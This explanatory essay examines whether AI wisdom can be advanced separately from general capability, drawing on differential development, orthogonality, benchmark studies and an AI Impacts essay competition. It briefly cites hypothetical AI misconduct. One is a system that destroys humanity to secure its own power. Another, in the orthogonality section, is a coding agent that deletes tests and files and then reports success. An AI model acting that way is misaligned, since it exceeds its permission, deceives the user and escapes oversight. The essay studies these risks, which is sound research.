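# Speeding up AI wisdom ahead of AI capability: why it depends on whether the two can be separated

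## Wisdom, capability and the idea of differential development

Some researchers who work on the risks of artificial intelligence want AI systems to become wiser faster than they become more capable. Their proposal combines two views that have separate origins. The first is that being smart is different from being wise. The second, which concerns technology policy, is that the order in which inventions arrive can matter a great deal.

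### Two accounts of wisdom

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and consequences of advanced AI, held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coordinated the judging, wrote in the announcement that wisdom is something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". By contrast, a planner can take a series of clever steps, each following sensibly from the last, but forget the plan's purpose along the way and end up working against the original goal.

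Suppose a hospital wants to see patients sooner. Its managers choose average waiting time as their measure, find that people with complicated conditions wait longest, and tighten the referral rules so that fewer of them join the list. The average falls, but the sickest patients now get no appointment. The managers had a competent reason for every step, and if they had been better at finding the next step, they would probably have reached this result faster.

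For Cotton-Barratt, wisdom also includes noticing that an old ontology, the set of categories people use to describe a situation, rests on a bad assumption. Checking a plan step by step won't catch such a mistake, because every step uses the same categories. Wisdom in this sense is thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, including errors about which goal to pursue.

This defines wisdom by its results and leaves open how a mind achieves them. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. The team, mostly psychologists and computer scientists, starts with the problems that call for wisdom. They call these problems intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot handle them. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, because nobody can list the possible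 outcomes, because the process that produces those outcomes changes while people are still learning it, or because the choice will alter what the chooser wants. A difficult integral has none of these features, which is roughly why we don't think of solving one as wise.

One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Another is Ron, a political consultant who prepares for an election by imagining that his candidate has already lost and asking what went wrong.

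Johnson and colleagues explain such behaviour with two layers of strategy. Object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers, include heuristics (rules of thumb that use little information), causal stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal procedures such as a risk score. People have many of these strategies, and they can conflict, as "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" do for Daphne. People therefore use a second layer, metacognitive strategies, to find the information that object-level strategies need, choose among those strategies when they conflict, and check whether the resulting answer is plausible.

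Daphne first shows intellectual humility by recognising that she does not understand the symptoms. She then looks for another perspective, considers whether something unusual about this patient limits the value of her colleague's expertise, and finally adopts his view. These steps govern how she uses her knowledge of cardiology but are not themselves part of that knowledge.

The two accounts partly overlap. The plausibility check should stop a plan that no longer serves its purpose, so the metacognitive account offers one explanation of how a wise planner avoids the error in Cotton-Barratt's example. But Daphne's humility may save only one patient, which hardly counts as avoiding a large-scale error. Cotton-Barratt's definition also leaves out concern for others and for the common good, which most psychological models of wisdom treat as central, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. A ruthless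 planner who never blundered in pursuit of an aim would satisfy at least part of the definition.

Both accounts also use one word for several abilities. One of these is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. According to Johnson and colleagues, existing tests of metacognition have concentrated on calibration because it is practical to measure, but they do not yet capture the richness of the everyday problems that call for wise judgment.

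Strategic competence, the skill of choosing goals and long-range plans in novel, high-stakes situations, is much harder to test. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, points out in *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* that high-level strategy gets little or no feedback from reality, so human evaluators have to judge it. A system could estimate very accurately how reliable its factual answers are and still choose a disastrous plan.

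### General capability

Researchers can measure capability better than they can measure wisdom. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks have little in common. General capability is the common factor behind these scores, and researchers usually estimate it from a set of benchmarks.

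Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks in *Benchmark correlations*. (A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so it falls surprisingly little when the kind of task changes.

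Epoch AI turns this regularity into a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it likens to an IQ test. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assigns each model one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows a logistic curve:

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steep slope means a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score. Epoch AI fits all the numbers together, so a model's result on a hard benchmark gives more information about its capability than a result on an easy one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

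The pattern persists in recent models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. Both analyses use data from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

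A dominant factor can also overstate how closely abilities depend on each other. About half the variation in Zhu's leading factor is associated with release date. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone would make abilities seem linked even if none of them drove the others. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on a withheld benchmark somewhat better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

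Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves a model at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI did find a faint second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and mathematics, and took it as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

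How wisdom relates to this factor is a separate question. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, retrieval from long documents, instruction following, and tasks that stand in for paid professional work. One deducts marks for hallucinated answers, which relates to calibration, but none tests whether a model would notice that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

### Differential development

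The policy half of the proposal goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development. He was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits, governments can enforce a ban only imperfectly, and for the most dangerous technologies one breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and hastening the beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies or abilities relative to dangerous ones.

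Bostrom gives biotechnology as one example. Vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and diagnostic sensors reduce the harm an engineered pathogen could do, so society should promote research on them and delay the development and spread of biological weapons for as long as possible. Suppose two countries end up with the same inventions, but one has vaccines and sensors before anyone can build such weapons and the other gets them ten years later. The first country is far safer during those ten years.

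Bostrom counted work that advances attack and defence equally as neutral from a security perspective, except when countries one considers responsible do it. The neutral category matters for any scheme of differential development, because a project meant to protect may turn out to advance attack as much as defence.

Bostrom's list of technologies worth hastening also included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He granted that it carried grave dangers, but thought people would eventually have to face those anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other risks, for instance by advising on policy. He was assuming that a sufficiently capable machine could give good advice.

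### How the two ideas met

The worry that knowledge outruns wisdom is much older than these ideas. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom. The essay takes the term "differential intellectual progress" from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who proposed it as a way to reduce risk. The term extends Bostrom's reasoning from technologies to kinds of understanding.

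The organisers of the AI Impacts competition applied that reasoning to the automation of thought. They believed that automated wisdom and philosophy could be a crucial target for differential technological development. An obvious objection is that a wiser AI system seems to be a better AI system, so people who fear that AI is advancing too fast have reason to be suspicious of such work. Cotton-Barratt included this objection in the announcement's list of questions: "isn't this all just AI capabilities work?"

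Cotton-Barratt begins the answer with "Maybe!" and grants that wisdom is a type of capability, and that doing it well probably requires general capabilities well beyond those of 2024. But at any given level of general intelligence, the capacity for wisdom may or may not keep up. The organisers feared that the ability to automate smart actions could outstrip the ability to automate wise ones. They claimed only that the problem might be, at least in part, one of differential development, and they asked for further analysis. Their suggested essay topics included whether the problem might be solved by default, and how much various training methods help with wisdom compared with other kinds of reasoning.

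AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* shows how unsettled the concept of wisdom remained. Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000, from a field of 90 entries, for essays arguing that much of wisdom is "amortised optimisation", which means applying the stored results of past experience and computation instead of searching for a solution on the spot. David Manley, a philosopher on the judging panel, objected that people can follow inherited practices wisely or superstitiously, so storage cannot be what distinguishes wisdom from superstition. He thought wisdom had more to do with good reasoning that others can inspect, and doubted that anyone should want AI systems whose seemingly deep insights people trust without seeing an argument. A developer would build rather different systems depending on which conception they adopted.

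Another prizewinner, Chris Leong, made the link to differential development explicit. Leong proposed a "wisdom explosion", by analogy with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in an accelerating loop. Leong argued that a wisdom explosion is plausibly achievable and looks potentially favourable to pursue because of its effect on the order of development.

Johnson and colleagues reach a similar position without using Bostrom's terms. They concede that building wise AI would be riskier than halting AI progress altogether. But they think trying to build it is clearly better than the actual alternative, in which developers rapidly advance capabilities without wise metacognition.

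### Whose errors

This wisdom could help human decision-makers or AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. Cotton-Barratt includes both, and for each distinguishes unwise actions from philosophical mistakes.

People sometimes do things that are predictably unwise and that they later regret. Advanced AI will put them in situations where experience is a poor guide, and good automated advice might help them make fewer such errors. They may also have to decide whether some AI systems are conscious or deserve rights, and a philosophical mistake there would have practical consequences. But an adviser helps only if people listen and have good reason to, so the organisers asked what proofs, audits or track record would let voters and officials correctly trust wise advice from a machine.

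An AI agent may act on its judgment without a person checking it first. Cotton-Barratt's extreme example is a system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and, on later reflection, wishes it had not. A wiser system might have reflected before acting. In a more exotic, philosophical example, a superintelligent system might wrongly accept or reject acausal trade, a form of cooperation between parties who cannot communicate and can only reason about what the other would do. Research in this area could lead to AI that is better at philosophy, or it could help people agree on which parts of their thinking not to hand over to AI. The organisers declined to say which of these dangers was the most serious because they considered the area too little explored.

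An AI system's wisdom may rise automatically as its general capability rises, in which case separate work on wisdom would be redundant or would itself be capabilities work. Alternatively, wisdom, or some part of it, may lag behind capability in a way that deliberate work could correct.

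## What it means for wisdom to be separable from capability

People who say that wisdom can come apart from capability may mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another. Four meanings need separate names:

- Wisdom is *statistically* separable if models of equal general capability differ in wisdom.
- It is *interventionally* separable if some action raises wisdom while general capability stays fixed.
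- It is *temporally* separable if wisdom does come with capability, but later.
- It is *conceptually* separable if a capable but unwise agent is a coherent possibility.

The case for working on wisdom in particular depends on the interventional sense of "separable", because a funder wants to know what the money can change. In this report, "separable" without a qualifier therefore means that someone can raise wisdom while holding general capability fixed.

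The conceptual sense is the weakest, since it requires only that a capable but unwise system be possible. One real example, even if it lasted only a month, would prove that. But the possibility of such a system doesn't show that one exists. The idea of a chess master who has never lost a game is coherent, for example, but that doesn't show how common such players are or how to train one.

### Equally capable models that differ

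An experiment with small, early models shows how much two equally capable systems can differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But the scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs in which the subject and object trade places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

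This is the pattern that statistical separability requires, although keeping track of who visited whom is not wisdom and one test does not measure general capability. The pattern is not enough, because nobody had steered the better copies towards better grammar. The runs differed by chance, probably because, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, training can settle on many solutions that fit the data equally well.

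A developer could exploit that luck by training many copies and keeping the best one, which would count as an intervention. This works only if the test picks up real differences between the copies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, the top 15% of runs on one set of questions beat the average on a second set by only 0.09 percentage points. Error rates on the second set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of similar questions was 0.21. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so only about 7% of the variance reflected real differences between runs, and picking the best run would have been nearly pointless. For the larger size, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so about 86% of the variance was real and picking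 the best run would have been worthwhile.

### What a correlation can settle

Researchers usually test for statistical separability with a capability correlation, the rank correlation across models between scores on a trait and general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used it to check whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They combined each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks into one score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They call a correlation below 0.4 low. Their reference point for a high one is 0.815, the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same thing.

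Suppose a test of wise judgment has a capability correlation of 0.8, nearly as high as the correlation between two rival maths exams. Capability then accounts for 64% of the variance in the models' wisdom ranks (0.8 squared), leaving 36% unexplained. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so the typical spread in wisdom ranks among models of equal capability would still be about 60% as wide as among all models.

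Some of that 36% may be measurement error. If only 80% of the variance on each test reflects real differences between models, scores for two perfectly correlated traits would still show a correlation of only about 0.8. In that case, all of the 36% would be measurement error, and equally capable models would be equally wise.

Even if the true correlation between wisdom and capability is close to 1, developers may still be able to raise wisdom separately, because the correlation only describes models built with the methods used so far. Suppose that the richer schools in a district teach both mathematics and music better, and that no school has ever spent extra money on music alone. The schools will rank almost identically in the two subjects, yet any of them could improve its music teaching alone by hiring a music teacher. Similarly, if few developers have trained specifically for wisdom, most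 of the variation in wisdom between models will come from factors such as more data and computing power, which also raise capability. Ren and colleagues accept that new training techniques can change how closely a trait correlates with capability, and they recommend rechecking the correlations as those techniques spread.

They also argue that a trait highly correlated with capability will probably improve in more capable models anyway, so safety researchers may do better to work on something else. This suggests that intervention may be unnecessary, but leaves open whether it is possible.

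A low correlation has the opposite weakness. It may show that a trait varies independently of capability, but the variation may come from chance differences in training that nobody knows how to reproduce, as with the BERT copies.

The direct test of interventional separability is to apply a method meant to make a model wiser, and measure that model's wisdom and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons, citing image recognition, where early studies controlled for capability and later ones drifted away from doing so. Their complaint is about incentives, though, and a careful comparison still gives far better evidence about causation than a correlation can.

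### Default wisdom, required wisdom and the shortfall

Knowing that someone could raise wisdom does not establish that anyone needs to. Some notation helps here. Let *C* be a system's general capability. Its default wisdom, *W*₀(*C*), is the wisdom a system of that capability has when nobody works on wisdom in particular. Required wisdom, *R*(*C*), is the wisdom needed to use that much capability without a catastrophic mistake. If *W* is the system's actual wisdom, the wisdom shortfall is

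shortfall = *R*(*C*) − *W*

When nobody intervenes, *W* equals *W*₀(*C*). The table gives a model with made-up numbers. In it, required wisdom rises in step with capability, and the last three columns show three ways default wisdom might behave.

| Capability *C* | Required wisdom *R*(*C*) | *W*₀(*C*) keeps pace | *W*₀(*C*) falls behind for good | *W*₀(*C*) falls behind, then catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
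| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 34 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

If default wisdom keeps pace with capability, there is never a shortfall for separate work on wisdom to fix. If it falls behind permanently, the shortfall grows by 5 points at each step and reaches 20 at a capability of 50. A one-off improvement of 5 points would remove the shortfall at a capability of 20 but leave one of 15 at a capability of 50, so somebody would have to keep adding wisdom.

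If default wisdom catches up later, the shortfall peaks at 12 in the middle and is gone by the end. This is the temporal sense of separability. Whether the dangerous period lasts weeks or years depends on how quickly capability rises, which the table doesn't show. Catching up later also wouldn't prevent a catastrophic mistake made at a capability of 30.

The capability correlation is exactly 1 in all three columns because default wisdom rises at every step and a rank correlation ignores the size of the steps. A perfect correlation is therefore compatible with no shortfall, a temporary one or a permanent one, so a high correlation does not show that wisdom will be sufficient without deliberate effort.

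The columns also don't show whether anyone could raise *W* above the default. If nobody knew how to reduce a permanent shortfall, it would be a reason to slow capability down, but a poor reason to fund work on wisdom.

The model simplifies required wisdom, *R*, more than anything else. How much wisdom a system needs depends on what people let it do. A hospital needs less wisdom from an AI system that drafts appointment letters than from the same system writing the referral rules. Restricting a system's use therefore lowers *R* and shrinks the shortfall without making the system wiser. The model also treats *R* as a sharp threshold, but in practice a system has some probability of making a catastrophic mistake, and people have to decide how much risk to accept.

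### What a single number hides

A system can be strong in one part of wisdom and weak in another. Treating wisdom as a single number simplifies the arithmetic but omits this difference. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes a profile with nine components. Seven measure qualities of a piece of advice, such as whether its strength matches the evidence, whether it considers the people affected, and whether it allows for delayed consequences. The other two measure whether the system responds adequately after a relevant fact changes and whether it keeps to a sound decision when nothing relevant has changed.

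Piran illustrates the last two with a fictional request to publish research data. A good adviser withholds the file of individual records and suggests a summary instead. The adviser releases the summary once it passes its checks, and still withholds the original file when the sponsor simply demands it. When an audit finds that the summary could expose individual records, the adviser pauses its release, maintains the pause when the sponsor asks again more confidently, and releases a corrected version after a review.

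A system that refuses to release anything at any stage responds adequately to one of the three relevant changes, for a score of 1/3. It scores one out of one on steadiness, because that measure counts only the occasions when its previous answer was right. Averaging the two scores gives 2/3, which is too high for a system that always refuses, so Piran uses the lower score, 1/3.

The same choice can decide whether a shortfall shows up at all. Another of Piran's hypothetical systems has components between 0.75 and 0.90, with an average of 0.84. If a job required 0.80 on every component, the system would seem wise enough judging by its average, but its weakest component, attention to delayed consequences, would fall short by 0.05. Piran says that using the weakest component is a value judgment, and it suits cases where one blind spot can ruin everything. Piran also reports critical failures,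 such as fabricating decisive evidence, separately from the scores.

It is still an open question whether the nine components predict good decisions better than capability does, and Piran has planned but not yet run the study that would test this. The components could turn out to measure mostly capability. Or each could relate to capability differently, with one keeping pace while another falls permanently behind, in which case there would be no single answer to whether wisdom is separable.

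### Being able to judge wisely and actually doing it

An AI system may have the capacity for wise judgment but not the disposition to use it unprompted. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a hospital's proposed referral rules have a flaw, and it explains at once that they would shut out the sickest patients. The next day, someone asks it to draft those same rules, and it does so without raising the problem.

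*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, by Carlsmith, distinguishes capacity from disposition for one part of wisdom. Advanced AI systems will have to extend human concepts to situations that nobody has met before. To do this, they must be both good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and disposed to do it. Carlsmith expects the capacity to come by default eventually, and worries more about the disposition.

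The distinction between capacity and disposition matters for separability because the two may respond to different kinds of work. If a system has the capacity for wisdom but seldom uses it, a developer might make it wiser by changing its habits, perhaps with little effect on its benchmark scores. If the capacity is missing, the developer has to teach the system to foresee consequences or weigh evidence better, which looks much more like ordinary capabilities research. Asking a model to look for a flaw tests only its capacity, so testing its disposition requires observing what it does when nobody mentions flaws.

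Aristotle made a version of this point in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that in an art, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs unwillingly, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom. A doctor who deliberately gives a wrong diagnosis may still be a skilled doctor, but a person who knowingly wrecks their own life is not wise. Practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense therefore includes the disposition to act well. Wisdom defined by its results includes it too, since a planner who could have avoided a disaster and didn't is not good at avoiding disasters.

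### Aristotle on cleverness

Aristotle also gave an early account of capability without wisdom. He defined cleverness as the ability to work out and carry out the steps toward whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise when the goal is noble but is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires virtue, because virtue sets the right goal and wickedness leaves people mistaken about what is worth pursuing. A clever but bad man may calculate correctly and get what he wanted, and do himself great harm as a result.

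In Aristotle's account, a person can be clever without being practically wise, but can't be practically wise without being clever. If capability and wisdom are related in the same way in AI systems, wisdom can't keep increasing at a fixed level of capability, because at some point the lack of capability becomes the limit.

Aristotle also says that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but that nobody expects to find a young man with practical wisdom, because it depends on familiarity with particular cases, which takes years of experience. He adds that philosophers such as Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things but didn't know what was to their own advantage. These are one observer's remarks about people he knew or had heard of, but they suggest that learning alone doesn't give humans practical wisdom. It isn't obvious whether a language model that has read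 about millions of lives should count as experienced on this account.

Aristotle's contrast between cleverness and practical wisdom does not show how often clever agents are unwise, or that anyone can make a particular agent wiser. His notion of wisdom is also richer than Cotton-Barratt's because it requires good ends, so a ruthless planner who never blunders would not count as practically wise. Clever agents may therefore lack practical wisdom partly because their ends are bad, so the contrast does not establish that very competent minds make huge mistakes.

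### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known modern argument of this type is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For instance, an extremely intelligent machine could have making as many paperclips as possible as its only final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent goal of being stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

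Bostrom's thesis separates wisdom from intelligence less than it first seems to, because it separates only the choice of final goal from intelligence. An ideal paperclip maximiser does not lose sight of what its plan is for or confuse a convenient measure with the thing it wants. The hospital managers did confuse the two when they let waiting time stand in for health, and better means-ends reasoning about health would have helped them notice. Avoiding such errors is part of wisdom, but it is also part of what Bostrom calls intelligence.

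A strange final goal counts as an error only if final goals can be mistaken, and Bostrom deliberately stays neutral on whether they can. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom says only that the man need not be unintelligent. So anyone who calls the paperclip maximiser unwise relies on a further premise about which goals are worth having.

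In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) uses orthogonality to argue for a stronger separation. Chang defines intelligence as pursuing a given goal and wisdom as asking whether to pursue it. The opposing view, which Chang calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will look far ahead, consider the people it affects and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these affect whether it achieves its goals. Chang answers that if intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false.

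That argument succeeds against the claim that capability strictly implies wisdom, if one accepts Chang's definitions. It does little against the more plausible claim that systems tend to become wiser as developers make them more capable by the usual methods, because one conceivable exception doesn't refute a tendency. Bostrom notes that even if a goal can logically be combined with superintelligence, the combination may not be easy to build. Chang nonetheless concludes that wisdom must be "installed, not deduced", but experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can install it.

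Chang's example of a coding agent has a similar gap. A user tells the agent to clean up a software project, and it deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. Chang takes this as intelligence without wisdom. But a better programmer would know what the tests were for, so the fault might disappear as capability rose. The example would support statistical separability if two equally capable agents received the instruction and only one deleted the tests, and interventional separability if some change to the agent stopped this behavior without changing its capability.

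Critics have made related complaints about orthogonality in the debate over AI risk. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses advocates of treating the claim that an unfriendly AI is theoretically possible as if it showed that one is likely. According to *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the important question is whether an agent vastly smarter than any human would work out that some things aren't worth doing. Imagining a clever paperclip maximiser doesn't answer this question, which is about default wisdom.

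The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) conclude the standard argument that AI threatens human survival is invalid, because one premise relies on *general* intelligence and the other, orthogonality, relies only on *instrumental* intelligence. Häggström (2021) defends the argument but accepts that their version of it captures much of how researchers in the field think. Whoever is right, the distinction matters for wisdom too. Researchers estimate general capability from existing models, most of which learned from huge amounts of human writing, whereas Bostrom's intelligence is an idealised skill that any possible mind might have. Final goals could be independent of that skill and still be closely tied to general capability.

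Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* takes a position between orthogonality and the "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals converge as intelligence increases. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explains that, on this middle view, an agent can't be neatly divided into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which intelligence doesn't affect. Some of what people call values depends on an agent's language, its picture of itself and the limits of its reasoning, so those values shift as its thinking improves. A capable but unwise agent is still possible on this view, but a developer who changed either its capability or its values would probably affect the other, and would have to measure both.

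## The argument, premise by premise

Whether wisdom is separable matters because a practical argument depends on it. People who favour work on wisdom rarely spell the argument out, but it needs four premises:

1. More wisdom relative to capability lowers the risk of catastrophe.
2. Default wisdom will fall short of required wisdom at a time when it matters.
3. Some work raises wisdom at a fixed level of general capability.
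4. Other people will not do that work anyway, or not in time.

If all four are true, wisdom deserves separate effort, though how much depends on what else the money could buy.

Most of these premises have a counterpart in the announcement of the AI Impacts competition. Cotton-Barratt asked entrants for both technical and social reasons why the problem might solve itself. A technical solution by default would refute premise 2, and a social one would refute premise 4. Premise 3 appears in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Forethought contrasts using AI to understand the world, through forecasting, policy analysis or philosophy, with using it to build new technologies. It points out that the contrast matters for decisions only if somebody can speed up one side separately.

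The argument depends on premise 2 less than it seems to. Required wisdom isn't really a sharp threshold, so a system that is already wise enough might still become slightly safer if it were wiser, and the other three premises would justify a little work to make it so. But without a serious shortfall in wisdom, the benefit would probably be small.

### If wisdom simply tracks capability

A sceptic may object that wisdom just tracks capability. This can mean two things, and they refute different premises.

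The sceptic may mean that default wisdom rises fast enough to meet the requirement at every level of capability. If that is true, premise 2 is false and separate work on wisdom is redundant. Chang, who rejects the idea that wisdom is only more intelligence, grants that smarter systems on average deal better with long horizons and with the people they affect. But this trend does not show that wisdom rises fast enough. Default wisdom rose in every column of the earlier table, including the one where the shortfall kept growing.

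The sceptic may instead mean that wisdom depends only on capability. Then premise 3 is false, and any project that makes a system wiser does so by making it more capable, so the project is capabilities work.

That can be worse than useless. Take the case in the table where default wisdom falls behind for good. At a capability of 30, the system has 20 points of wisdom and needs 30, so the shortfall is 10. A project sets out to add 5 points of wisdom and succeeds. But a wisdom of 25 comes only with a capability of 40, which requires 40 points of wisdom, so the shortfall is now 15. More generally, suppose each extra point of capability adds *w* points of default wisdom and *r* points of required wisdom. Adding Δ*W* points of wisdom then takes Δ*W*/*w* points of capability, and

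change in shortfall = Δ*W* × (*r*/*w* − 1)

The shortfall grows whenever *r* is larger than *w*, which is to say whenever wisdom was already falling behind.

If default wisdom falls behind and later catches up, the effect of raising capability depends on timing. Moving from a capability of 20 to 30 raises the shortfall from 8 to 12, but moving from 30 to 40 cuts it to 6. Someone could therefore defend disguised capabilities work as a way to get through the period of large shortfall quickly, but they should say openly that they are arguing for speeding up AI.

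It can be hard to tell in advance which projects fall into this category. In the AI Impacts competition, Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel argued that language models need "cross-context deduction" (roughly, drawing inferences across separate sources or domains) to do philosophy well, and they suggested ways to train it. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, enjoyed the paper but guessed in comments published by AI Impacts that success would be bad on balance, because the boost to philosophy would not justify the advance in dangerous capabilities.

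A large part of research is working out what the problem is, what people already know about it and what follows from that. A commenter on *AI for AI for epistemics*, a later Forethought article, infers from this that a general improvement in AI systems' ability to find the truth might raise their capability just as much. The commenter doubts that the capability gain has to be equally large, and only training experiments can show how large it is.

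Even when default wisdom falls short, work on wisdom can be redundant because somebody else would have filled the gap, in which case premise 4 fails. Forethought worries about the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. A carefully designed forecasting procedure may help this year's model and be useless to the next one. Companies also have strong incentives to build agents that can work on long tasks. Better agents would also be better forecasters, so a charity that builds them adds little.

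Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) warn in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* that outside investment may displace work the market would have paid for, so that progress falls back to its old path once the investment stops. They don't think this makes such investment pointless, because the market may take a year or two to adjust and the effect should be weaker for applications that few customers will pay for.

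The two bad outcomes require different evidence. Researchers can find out whether some training was disguised capabilities work by measuring a model's wisdom and capability before and after it. These measurements can't show whether the training was redundant, because the next model might have been just as wise without it.

Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, is more hopeful about premises 3 and 4. On premise 3, Leong argues that the wisest people one knows are not all brilliant, so developers could perhaps build wise systems on fairly weak models, with less spillover. Leong admits that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, counts somewhat against this. On premise 4, Leong argues that reckless developers value wisdom less than capability and so are unlikely to do the work themselves. Leong presents these arguments as preliminary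 and gives no measurements to support them. If reckless developers do value wisdom less, they may also be the least likely to seek wise advice, even though they need it most.

### Useful work when wisdom is not separable

Even if premise 3 is false and nobody can make a model wiser without making it more capable, some work on wisdom would still be worth doing.

The hospital managers who cut waiting times by turning away the sickest patients might have had a wise AI adviser and never consulted it. Persuading them to use it would improve their decisions without changing the model. Forethought treats this kind of work, on the spread of AI-produced information and appropriate trust in it, as a separate category that is no less important than making AI systems better at finding the truth. One of its examples is an independent organisation that evaluates how truthful popular AI systems are.

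The trust has to be appropriate because people can also trust a bad adviser. *AI for AI for epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", in which people trust an early but mediocre tool, so more of them use it, and that wider use makes it more trusted. If the tool also disparages its competitors, better tools may never displace it. The article predicts that AI systems will do more and more of the work of building such tools, and that the hard part will eventually be getting people to trust the right ones.

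Someone also has to apply wise systems to the decisions that matter most. Forethought can equally imagine leading AI developers using their systems as forecasters and strategic analysts and sharing the results with other institutions, or using them almost entirely for technical research. It would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Two other entrants in the AI Impacts competition, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, proposed advisers for governments that would answer both the questions officials asked and the ones they should have asked.

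Adoption and direction are real exceptions if separability concerns the model's own wisdom, which is what sceptics about separability usually have in mind. One could instead treat the whole hospital, managers and software together, as the "system". Getting the managers to consult the adviser then makes that system wiser with the same model, which is a form of separability. This description is also fair, and Leong imagines a wisdom explosion among people and AI systems working together, perhaps across several organisations.

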